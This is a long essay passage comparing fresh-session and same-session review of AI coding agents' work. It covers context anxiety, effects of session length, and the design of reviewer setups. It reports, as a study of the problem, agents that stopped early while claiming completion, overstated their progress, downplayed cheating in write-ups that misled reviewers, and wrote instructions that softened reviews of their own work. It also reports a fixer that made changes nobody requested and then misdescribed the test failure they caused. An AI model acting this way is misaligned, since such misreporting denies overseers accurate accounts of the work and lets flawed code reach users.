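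Song's study provides little evidence for or against fresh review. Its estimate slightly favours fresh review, mostly because of fewer false alarms, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the self-review condition may not have been actual self-review. The essay study supports the idea that history distorts judgment, though it shows inflated scores rather than a poorer ability to tell good essays from weak ones.

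I therefore think the claim is somewhat more likely than not to be true for short exchanges, and that it is nearly untested for sessions that last hours.

A direct test would be fairly simple. When an agent finishes a task, an experimenter could copy the whole session, then ask the same question about the patch in both the copy and a new session that has the same request.

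## Whether standards fall as a session gets longer

The second claim is that an agent late in a session accepts work it would have rejected early on. To test this, an experimenter could save copies of a long session after 10, 100 and 200 steps, then have the agent in each copy judge the same patches, half of them sound and half faulty. Each patch would need a separate copy of the session, so that one verdict couldn't influence the next. The patches should come from a different project, because the agent learns more about its own project as the session goes on, which could hide a decline in its standards.

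No published study appears to have run this test. The table shows the results to expect under each of four explanations for poor work at the end of a session.

| Explanation | Faulty patches approved late in the session | Sound patches approved late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| The approval threshold falls | More | More |
| Sensitivity falls | More | Fewer |
| The agent tends to finish early | About the same | About the same |
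| The remaining work is harder | The same | The same |

In the third case, the agent can still recognise faulty work when asked to judge it, but it stops anyway. In the fourth, nothing about the agent has changed.

The closest existing study, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), examines human reviewers rather than coding agents. It compares the early and late reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews per person. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This could mean that reviewers lowered their standards, but they saw different patches early and late, and the later ones may have been better.

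A test on agents would also need separate results for each model, because an average over several models could hide a real change in each. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that additional context from peers raised some language models' ratings of an identical answer and lowered others'.

### Context anxiety

Most of the evidence on timing concerns agents that stop too soon. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Developers call this "context anxiety". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined the term for the same model.

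Compaction wasn't enough to solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5, but a context reset worked. In a reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets made the harness slower and more complicated, and used more tokens.

Compaction also frees most of the window, so if the agent still wraps up early afterwards, a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. But a reset both clears the history and gives the new agent a written list of the remaining work, and the list itself may keep the agent from stopping early. Anthropic doesn't report a test that separates the effect of the list from the effect of clearing the history.

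Anthropic has published two accounts of what happened with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model "largely removed" the behaviour, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. The other, *Scaling Managed Agents*, describes the behaviour as "gone" and the resets as "dead weight". Neither account reports how often the behaviour occurred.

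Anthropic reports a run of about four hours in which Opus 4.6 built a music production program. The building agent worked coherently for over two hours without the division into small stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. Anthropic doesn't say whether context anxiety occurred. But the agent left some features as stubs, including a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything, and a separate evaluator had to point this out.

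### When Greenblatt's agents stopped

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observes that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, which seems to contradict Anthropic's accounts. He adds that the model sometimes stopped after a lot of work even when it wasn't near the limit. With Opus 4.6, the problem was less severe and tended to appear at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

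Both accounts of Opus 4.5 may be accurate. Anthropic was comparing it with Sonnet 4.5, which had a more serious problem. Anthropic's harness also divided the work into stages and had a separate agent check each one, so an early stop would have done less damage. Greenblatt saw the problem even with Claude Code's default settings.

Opus 4.6 slackened at 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, though this range is a rough guess. Its window held 1 million tokens, so it was only 50% to 70% full. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that a model slackens because it is about to run out of space. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so if the number of tokens alone determined when a model slackened, Opus 4.6 would have done so much earlier, unless it tolerates more. Greenblatt thinks the larger window accounts for most of the practical improvement and that the underlying tendency is only moderately weaker.

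He suspects that training may have rewarded finishing early or punished running out of context. Whatever the cause, the behavior he describes seems more like a tendency to finish early than a loss of judgment, because his agents could still tell that the work was incomplete and usually admitted it when he asked. He also says that once an agent had reached this state, it did any further task in the most minimal way possible. A new task isn't necessarily harder than the old one, so difficulty may not explain the minimal work, but he didn't give the same tasks to new sessions for comparison.

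### Giving up on a puzzle

The only systematic study of context anxiety, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), used a puzzle instead of code. It tested six models on 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, and the longest versions took 4,095 moves. Every version fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then checked each model's reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

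| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing its limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 did fairly well on these puzzles, although Anthropic had redesigned a harness to account for its "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work too early in long sessions. Each puzzle took a single reply, so none of them tested the model in a long session. Giving up on a puzzle at the outset may have little to do with wrapping up early after hours of work.

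Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens required by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after they had finished, and the paper describes the estimate both as the tokens the model had used and as the tokens a solution required. If the models were estimating the tokens for a full solution, giving up would itself produce an overestimate, because the actual count would cover only the work done before they stopped.

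Reducing the worry didn't always help much. Training a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such statements lowered its rate of detected anxiety on seven-disk puzzles from 0.63 to 0.34, but raised its accuracy only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Most of the puzzles it had been giving up on were apparently also too hard for it. Some agents that say a task is too long may therefore be unable to do it, even if length isn't the reason.

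### Stopping early in a short session

Agents also stop too early in sessions that aren't especially long. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program. The agent gets the documentation and can run the original to compare results, but can't see the tests that determine its score. On sixteen hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for an average of 32 minutes and passed 56.4% of the hidden tests.

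The researchers read 17 of these runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. The checks were narrow. For example, an agent rebuilding a database tool never connected its version to a database. Adding one sentence that told the agent to try out the original program's whole interface first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing raised the average score by 6.7 points. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of the improvement.

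This is evidence that standards are too low, or checks too weak, from the beginning of a session, not that they decline. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes on average and passed 73.5% of the tests, and the extra sentence no longer helped. If longer sessions by themselves made agents stop at a worse point, the effect should have been larger in this model.

On smaller tasks, agents often keep working after they have succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) examines runs of open models such as Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. In several settings, the text in the context window grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run. Finishing early is therefore not a general tendency of coding agents. The extra work doesn't show that the agents had high standards, though, since they couldn't know that their patch would pass.

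### Accuracy and the length of the input

An agent could also get worse at judging code as its context window fills up. The main evidence is a set of experiments by the database company Chroma. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks that stayed equally difficult while the input grew.

In one test, researchers hid a sentence in a long collection of essays and asked models a question that the sentence answered, such as what writing advice the author got from a college classmate. They repeated this at eight input lengths and with the sentence in eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence had less in common. Some versions included sentences that almost answered the question, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One of these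 reduced accuracy, and four reduced it further.

A long coding session contains plenty of text like this. In the caching fix, for example, the abandoned attempt to use the customer's display name is close to the correct solution but wrong. A reviewer that confuses the two may approve a bad patch or reject a good one, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Song cites context rot as a reason to review in a new session, where the work typically takes up 5,000 tokens or less.

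However, the experiments measured how well models find and copy information, not how well they judge code. The models tested are also all more than a year old. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 improved substantially at finding information in long inputs, so the effect may be smaller now. It probably hasn't disappeared, since Anthropic still warns developers about it.

### A model's own earlier mistakes

The contents of the context window may matter as much as how full it is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total. If "drive" is worth 14 and "alone" is worth −3, the model should answer 14 after the first word and 11 after the second. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3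 and Gemma3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. The more wrong answers the researchers added to the history, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

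Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, were still almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, that may mean giving another wrong answer.

Asking the models to check their earlier answers didn't fully solve the problem. It helped the Gemma3 models at first but used up their context sooner, and the models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Letting a model see only its most recent turns worked better. This is possible when the task is to keep a running total, but a coding agent often needs to know what happened much earlier in the session.

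Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that they may have worked more independently because their earlier thinking was no longer in the context window. The second explanation wouldn't apply to Anthropic's newer Opus and Sonnet models, whose thinking stays in the window by default.

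The researchers also estimated that similar behaviour occurred in about 20% to 48% of failed runs on more realistic tasks, depending on the benchmark. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that repeats a mistake may not know how to solve the problem. The main experiment shows a loss of ability that depends on the model's own history, but it did not measure the threshold, since the models never had to decide whether an answer was good enough.

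### What compaction loses

Compaction removes old mistakes from the window, but it can also remove information the agent needs. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where an agent can look up anything it has forgotten. Agents still solved fewer tasks as the space for their history shrank, and even with summaries the decline was much sharper on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) adds that consistency suffers first, with the share of tasks an agent solves in all three attempts falling faster than the share it solves at least once.

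An agent that has lost part of its history may also work longer. The training report *T1* (2026) describes a faulty setup in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated work they had already done, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone looking only at the number of turns might have mistaken the repeated work for thoroughness.

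These results again concern ability, not the approval threshold.

### Code that gets worse without a long session

Developers sometimes infer falling standards from the code itself, which gets messier as a project goes on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other languages, more complex searches and automatic fixes. The agent always builds on its own earlier code without knowing what the next stage will require.

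One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overcomplicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of branches in the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or about 67%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of a list of wasteful patterns.

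Across 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 public Python projects. The share of stages that passed the tests of their core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240.

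Every stage began in a new session without the earlier conversation, so the decline can't come from a long session, even though it looks like an agent's standards slipping. In each new session, the agent started with the code from the previous one and had to add features to a program that was already harder to change.

Instructions to avoid bad habits raised the quality of the code. For GPT-5.5, they lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, although the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with this stricter standard at the start of each session, the code still got worse from stage to stage in most cases.

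### Why harder work at the end is a serious confound

The same thing can happen within a single session. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, and this never changes. A project has 26 easy jobs and 14 hard ones, and the agent does most of the easy ones first:

| Part of the session | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Expected completions | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
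| First half | 18 | 2 | 17.2 of 20 | 86% |
| Second half | 8 | 12 | 13.2 of 20 | 66% |

The completion rate falls by 20 points, even though the agent is as able and as strict as before. Greenblatt's agents mostly skipped the trickier parts of a task, so if those parts tend to come last, their position could explain some of the decline he saw.

Mistakes also accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and the agent never corrects itself, the chance of no mistakes is about 90% after 10 steps and 13% after 200. Later work therefore builds on more mistakes, even if the error rate stays constant.

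Hard tasks produce long sessions, so a correlation between long sessions and bad results reveals very little about how length affects an agent. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the relationship between run length and success changes direction depending on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for task difficulty.

None of these studies shows that an agent's standard for accepting work falls as a session goes on. The evidence that agents tend to finish early comes mainly from developers' reports, and the experiments on declining ability used simpler tasks or older models.

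### New and resumed sessions on the same code

One experiment does hold the remaining work constant. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard ProgramBench tasks for up to 20 hours, telling them to continue whenever they stopped. After 8 to 12 hours, when scores were rising only slowly, the researchers continued from the same code in two ways: they resumed the agent's old session, with compaction, and separately ran a series of new three-hour sessions, each starting with an empty context window.

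The new sessions made faster progress than the resumed ones over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both had the same work left to do, so harder work can't explain the difference. The long history must have slowed the resumed sessions.

The clearest case was GPT-6.1 Sol's rebuild of a program that displays the differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later, the program still passed the same tests as before. The new sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many of the program's options, and got it to pass 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

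The agents had to keep working and never had to approve anything, so this measures neither the threshold nor sensitivity. It does suggest that an agent with a long history looks for faults in fewer places. If it did the same in a self-review, it would miss faults outside the area it had been working on, which would lower its sensitivity.

In the other five comparisons, the final scores were close. Each comparison used only a few runs, and in the study's ordinary runs, two attempts with the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. The resumed sessions mostly caught up because they had hours to do so, which an agent that stops as soon as its own checks pass doesn't have.

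## Separate reviewers in working systems

Teams that let agents work for hours often have a separate session review the result. Their systems show what these reviewers catch in real projects and how the reviewers fail, but the teams rarely compare a fresh-session review with a self-review of the same code.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre.

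The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in them would spread to later work. The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviews its own work before handing it over. The evaluator then decides whether the sprint passes.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract that states what the generator will build and how to check that it works. The contract for the level editor of a game-making program listed 27 criteria. The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would, and tests the server and the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed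 list of faults.

The evaluator can therefore check a running program against criteria written before the code, without relying on the generator's account of its work. But it may not be fresh in the sense used here. It helped write the contract, and Anthropic says the agents ran as one continuous session across the whole build, so it may have carried over its verdicts on earlier sprints.

A separate evaluator wasn't enough by itself. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent," the engineer writes. In early runs, the evaluator had a low approval threshold. It found real faults, then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also had low sensitivity, because it tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grades were reasonable. Even then,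 the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

Anthropic argues for separation on the grounds that making a standalone evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. This is an engineer's judgment, and the account includes no measurements of either.

The engineer gave the harness and a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to input. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a working game, although a character could overlap with a platform and one wall was too high to jump.

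The two runs differed in much more than review. The planner had turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints. A single agent given 20 times the budget might also have discovered that its game didn't work. The comparison supports the harness as a whole but can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The engineer later moved to Opus 4.6, dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the program only at the end. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In the music program mentioned earlier, which cost about $124 to build, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this.

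*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, adding a separate grader with a rubric (a written list of criteria) raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Some of the improvement may have come from the rubric, since an agent that checked its own work against the same list might also have improved.

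### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the checks on a typical change. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that looks for common coding errors), and a subagent reads the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. The change also gets a separate security review.

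According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's post, the reviewers read the change against the whole repository and the purpose stated in the pull request. A finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree on it, and purely stylistic comments are left out. Every comment blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for closing the thread. A classifier then rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

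From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have gone up. For example, if merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, there would be 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

These figures can't isolate the effect of a fresh context, for several reasons.

- The fresh review is one of many checks. The outcome also depends on the tests, the security review, human approval and a final run of all checks before merging. Critical changes still got a manual review in July, as Willison reported.
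- Automated review was not new in June. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* covers the launch of the public version in March, when Anthropic was already running it on every pull request. Improvements to the reviewers may have helped, but their mere presence can't explain a change that began three months later.
- The changes may have been different. If agents submitted many more small, safe changes, the reverted share would fall even if the reviewers caught nothing extra. The models that wrote the code may also have improved.
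- A revert is only one way to deal with a bug. The team releases most new behaviour behind flags, which are switches that it can turn off without reverting any code.

The team does test its reviewers more directly. It collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, had engineers confirm where each bug was, and runs the reviewer on this set every day, which measures recall. To track false alarms, the team sorts the reviewer's comments by how people responded to them. The summary includes no scores from either measure.

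It does give figures on how many rounds of review a change needs. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixes in a single night. The team found that about 59% of the code the reviewer had kept flagging had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time.

After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The change saved time, but a reviewer can also finish sooner by reporting fewer problems, so these figures don't show that the reviewer became more accurate.

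### Reviewers that share a model

Every AI reviewer in this process appears to be Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that votes from copies of one model aren't independent, because the copies may share a blind spot. In paddo's trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The trials measured writing code rather than reviewing it, but a model that repeatedly makes a mistake may well overlook the same mistake in review.

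Voting can remove false findings, but it wouldn't solve this problem because the voters can't report a bug that all the searching agents missed.

paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the logs contain 51 such reviews that paddo could match to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another let one user read a different user's files.

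The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs across about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews were of a single large pull request. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new rather than missed. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The log also doesn't include another fresh Claude review of the same changes, the comparison needed to support the objection. Any second review might find something the first one missed. If, for illustration, a change has ten bugs and each Claude review finds a random half of them, a second Claude review would find two or three new ones on average, without a different model. Anthropic's 50-round pull request shows that repeat reviews can keep finding old bugs even when all the reviewers are Claude.

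A fair test would give the same version of each change to a new Claude session and to another model, at the same level of effort, and count the additional real bugs each one found. Someone other than Claude should check the findings, because a blind spot that made Claude miss a bug could also lead it to dismiss a correct report of that bug. The other model may also be a better reviewer in general, as GPT-5.4 may have been in the planted-error experiments described earlier.

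Reviewers from the same model can catch serious mistakes. The blogger at techtrenches.dev had Claude Code connect a chat program to a language model service. The new code contained an insecure direct object reference, a security hole in which a program looks up a record by an ID in the user's request without checking that the user has access to it. Anyone could write to any chat by changing the ID. A review subagent running the same model found the hole before release.

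This shows that the model had the knowledge to recognise its own mistake, but the fresh context may not be why it did. The author doesn't report a self-review for comparison, and the subagent's instructions to look for security holes could also explain the result.

In the same project, two fresh reviewers missed a mistake. The program hid the copy button from users who weren't logged in, because one setting controlled both copying and rating a message. One reviewer called this correct, and the other approved of the simple code. The author saw that copying text is harmless while rating changes the database, and told the agent to separate the two. It's unclear from this example whether a different model would have questioned the shared setting.

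### How a worker can mislead its reviewer

A new session starts without the worker's history, but it usually reads something the worker wrote. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that a worker has accomplished something when it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when he told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When he asked for a critical review of the whole project, reviewers usually noticed cheating, but they often overstated how much the worker had achieved and understated how bad the cheating was.

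As a result, a reviewer's assessment of quality could be a poor guide to real progress. Runs that cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better, so a system that runs several agents and keeps the highest-scoring work could select for exaggeration.

Greenblatt also found that when workers started their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to much milder reviews. He tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems. The worker can also soften the findings, since a subagent reports to the main session first. A writer at techtrenches.dev has a standing rule that the agent must report all review findings word for word.

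A reviewer's instructions also affect what it catches. Greenblatt's reviewers were much less likely to miss cheating if he had asked about it and described the type. Similarly, in the earlier test, models explained a danger correctly once the question named it.

These are one user's impressions of two older models, and they don't include counts. Greenblatt still found reviewers useful. They often told workers that their results were greatly oversold, and when he told reviewers to ignore existing descriptions, they gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases. In the experiments on authorship, naming the author had little effect on ratings, so reviewers are probably misled by the worker's arguments rather than by knowing who wrote the code.

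### False alarms and missing reasons

A reviewer that knows too little makes the opposite mistake and flags problems that aren't there. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt in which engineers pasted a patch into a prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare replaced this with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicate findings and judges their severity. The company says the new system is impressively accurate, but it changed the prompt, the roles and the filtering together, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

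Estimates of the false alarm rate vary widely. In paddo's log, Claude rejected about one in four of the second models' findings. According to ITPro, Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Anthropic's reviewer may in fact raise fewer false alarms, since its agents vote on findings before an engineer sees them. But Anthropic's figure may also miss some, because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect, whereas Claude checked each finding for paddo.

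Some reports are wrong only because the reviewer doesn't know the reason for a choice. One of the security reviewers mentioned earlier reported missing authentication on a service designed to work without it. The Claude Code team sorts responses to its reviewer's comments, and puts "this behaviour is intentional" in a different category from "this finding is wrong". The summary doesn't include the number of comments in the first category.

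Unnecessary findings cause more trouble when an agent handles them. A person can ignore a trivial comment, but according to the Claude Code team, an agent responds to every one, and each response can lead to another round of review. The responses can also damage good code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Pro, using separate sessions to write the code, review it and fix what the reviewer found. The average score across the tasks didn't change significantly.

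In one part of the evaluation, Imbue used 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two were real problems or possible edge cases. After the fixes, one of the 15 patches was worse.

In another case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding code, which the reviewer had not asked for. That change broke an existing test, and Sonnet then described the failure as unrelated to its changes.

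Longer explanations made this more likely. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received only a summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. Telling the fixer that it could skip anything it wasn't confident about eliminated Sonnet's worst failures. However, Greenblatt's workers made excuses for unfinished work even though he had told them to be thorough, so someone else should check what the agent skips. Imbue suggests having a person do this.

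### What to give a reviewer

A reviewer needs facts it can check, but the worker's opinion of its own work can harm the review. The table shows how this distinction applies to the main kinds of material.

| Material | Give it to the reviewer? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The original request and any agreed criteria | Yes | Anthropic's evaluator used them to find missing features |
| The whole repository and a way to run the program | Yes | Cloudflare's first reviewer, given only a patch, asked for code that already existed; Anthropic's evaluator found faults by using the program |
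| Constraints that explain unusual choices | Yes, in a form that the reviewer can check | People at Anthropic answer some findings by saying that the behaviour is intentional; no direct test |
| Particular faults to look for | Yes, along with a general request | Greenblatt's reviewers missed cheating that he hadn't described |
| The worker's report and its arguments | Not before the reviewer has listed its findings | Write-ups misled Greenblatt's reviewers |
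| Review instructions written by the worker | No | Greenblatt got milder reviews from them |

The case for giving reviewers the user's request rests mostly on logic, since a reviewer can't tell that a feature is missing unless it knows the user asked for it. In *Cross-Context Review*, fresh reviewers scored lower when they also had the original prompt. But the measurements were noisy, and reviewers didn't need the request to recognise planted errors such as counting Saturday as a working day.

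The evidence for access to the whole repository is better, though it comes from companies describing their own products. Anthropic's *Code Review* says its agents examine each change in the context of the full codebase. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from the storage software TrueNAS. The reviewer found an old bug next to the code under review, and the bug was silently erasing stored encryption keys.

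Common advice is to withhold the worker's reasoning from the reviewer. GitLab's *Verify what agents produce* recommends a separate model, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning, but cites no measurements. The essay experiment described earlier supports this advice, since a judge that saw the conversation gave higher scores than one that didn't. Withholding goes too far if it also hides the constraints that the worker discovered.

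For the caching fix, the reviewer should get the user's complaint, the patch and the repository, and should be able to run the tests. The harness or the user should also tell it that the display name can't be part of the key because an older test would then fail, since the reviewer can confirm this by running that test. They should leave out the agent's statement that the fix is correct and all tests pass. Once the reviewer has listed its findings, the agent can respond to each one with its reasons, and a person or another fresh session can decide which findings are valid.

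## Explanations for the gap, tested against the evidence

Five explanations for the gap are worth testing, and more than one may be right. Each makes a prediction that at least some of the others don't. The remedy depends on the cause. If a worker's arguments make its reviewer lenient, it makes sense to withhold them. If models simply favour text that resembles their own, a fresh session won't help, and the reviewer has to be a different model. If the wording of the request matters most, a better question in the old session might be enough.

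### Consistency with earlier turns

A language model continues a conversation with text that fits what came before, and developers also train it to act as one coherent assistant. Suppose an agent has just written a patch for the caching bug, and the user asks it to rate the patch. In ordinary text, people seldom call a solution worthless right after offering it, so a high rating fits the conversation better than a low one, and the model becomes more likely to give it. This can happen even if the model has no wish to protect its work. Khullar and colleagues similarly conclude that training models to behave coherently can distort their evaluations, but they didn't compare models with more and less of this training.

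If this is right, a model's verdict on a patch should depend on whose turn contains it, even when the text is identical and nobody has argued for the patch. Ratings did shift this way in the experiments on authorship, while telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect.

A simpler test used multiple-choice questions. Models rated every option from 0 to 10, chose one, and rated them all again. As a control, the researchers also presented options the models hadn't chosen as if they had. Models tended to raise their ratings of the options they had actually chosen, whereas prominence in the conversation would have raised the rating of any option presented as chosen equally. The material included 1,000 invented questions with no right answer, for which knowledge can't justify a preference.

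Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a failing course of action because they started it. They cite Barry Staw's 1976 study *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The parallel is limited because a person stays committed after a break, whereas a new session without the earlier conversation has no record of the choice. Staw also studied people who invest too much, while the agents in Greenblatt's reports stopped too soon. Escalation may therefore resemble a model's favourable review of its own patch, but it doesn't explain unfinished work.

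The consistency explanation also doesn't fit the results for other models' patches well. If a model stands by whatever is in its earlier turns, it should stand by another model's patch placed there, yet such patches often gained little. Perhaps the model detects that the patch isn't its own and doesn't treat it as a commitment. If so, it can't report what it detects, because models asked directly which code was theirs did little better than guessing.

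Agents also don't defend their work for long. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted that a task was incomplete as soon as he asked, and models in another experiment accepted valid corrections to their own writing about as readily as other models did. Consistency could explain why a model's first verdict is too favourable, but the model often drops that verdict when asked directly.

### Anchoring on old reasons

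Suppose the agent fixing the cache notices that some requests have no customer ID. It decides not to handle them and writes, without checking, that such requests never reach this part of the program. When the user asks for a review an hour later, that claim is still in the context window, next to source files and test results that the agent did read, and nothing marks it as a guess. The agent treats it as a fact and approves the patch. This is anchoring, in which earlier information has too much influence on a later judgment.

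If anchoring explains the gap, the same sentence should also mislead a fresh reviewer when someone pastes it into the user's message. If consistency explains it, the fresh reviewer should not be misled, because it hasn't committed itself to anything.

Greenblatt's experience supports anchoring, since workers' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that had no part in the work. His post for Redwood Research adds that models tend to go along with the general tone of what they read. When earlier write-ups or messages contain misbehaviour, later agents seem to behave worse. The essay judge that gave higher scores when it saw the conversation also fits anchoring. But that conversation included the judge's own earlier scores and requests, so consistency would explain the result equally well.

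However, the model's stated reasons can't fully explain its leniency. Khullar and colleagues found the bias even when the conversation no longer contained the reasoning the model had produced while writing the patch, though a patch can still include comments that justify it.

Song attributes the weakness of same-session review to anchoring, but his experiment with planted errors is a poor test of this. The original conversation contained no argument for the errors, because a separate session had added them.

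His results by severity are also mixed:

| Severity of the planted error | Found by fresh review | Found by self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40% | 32% |
| Major | 29% | 32% |
| Minor | 18% | 22% |

Song didn't test these differences for significance. A real test of anchoring would use errors the agent had itself made and justified, and remove only the justification. Anchoring may matter more in long sessions, which contain more unverified statements, but no experiment has measured this.

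### Training that rewards looking finished

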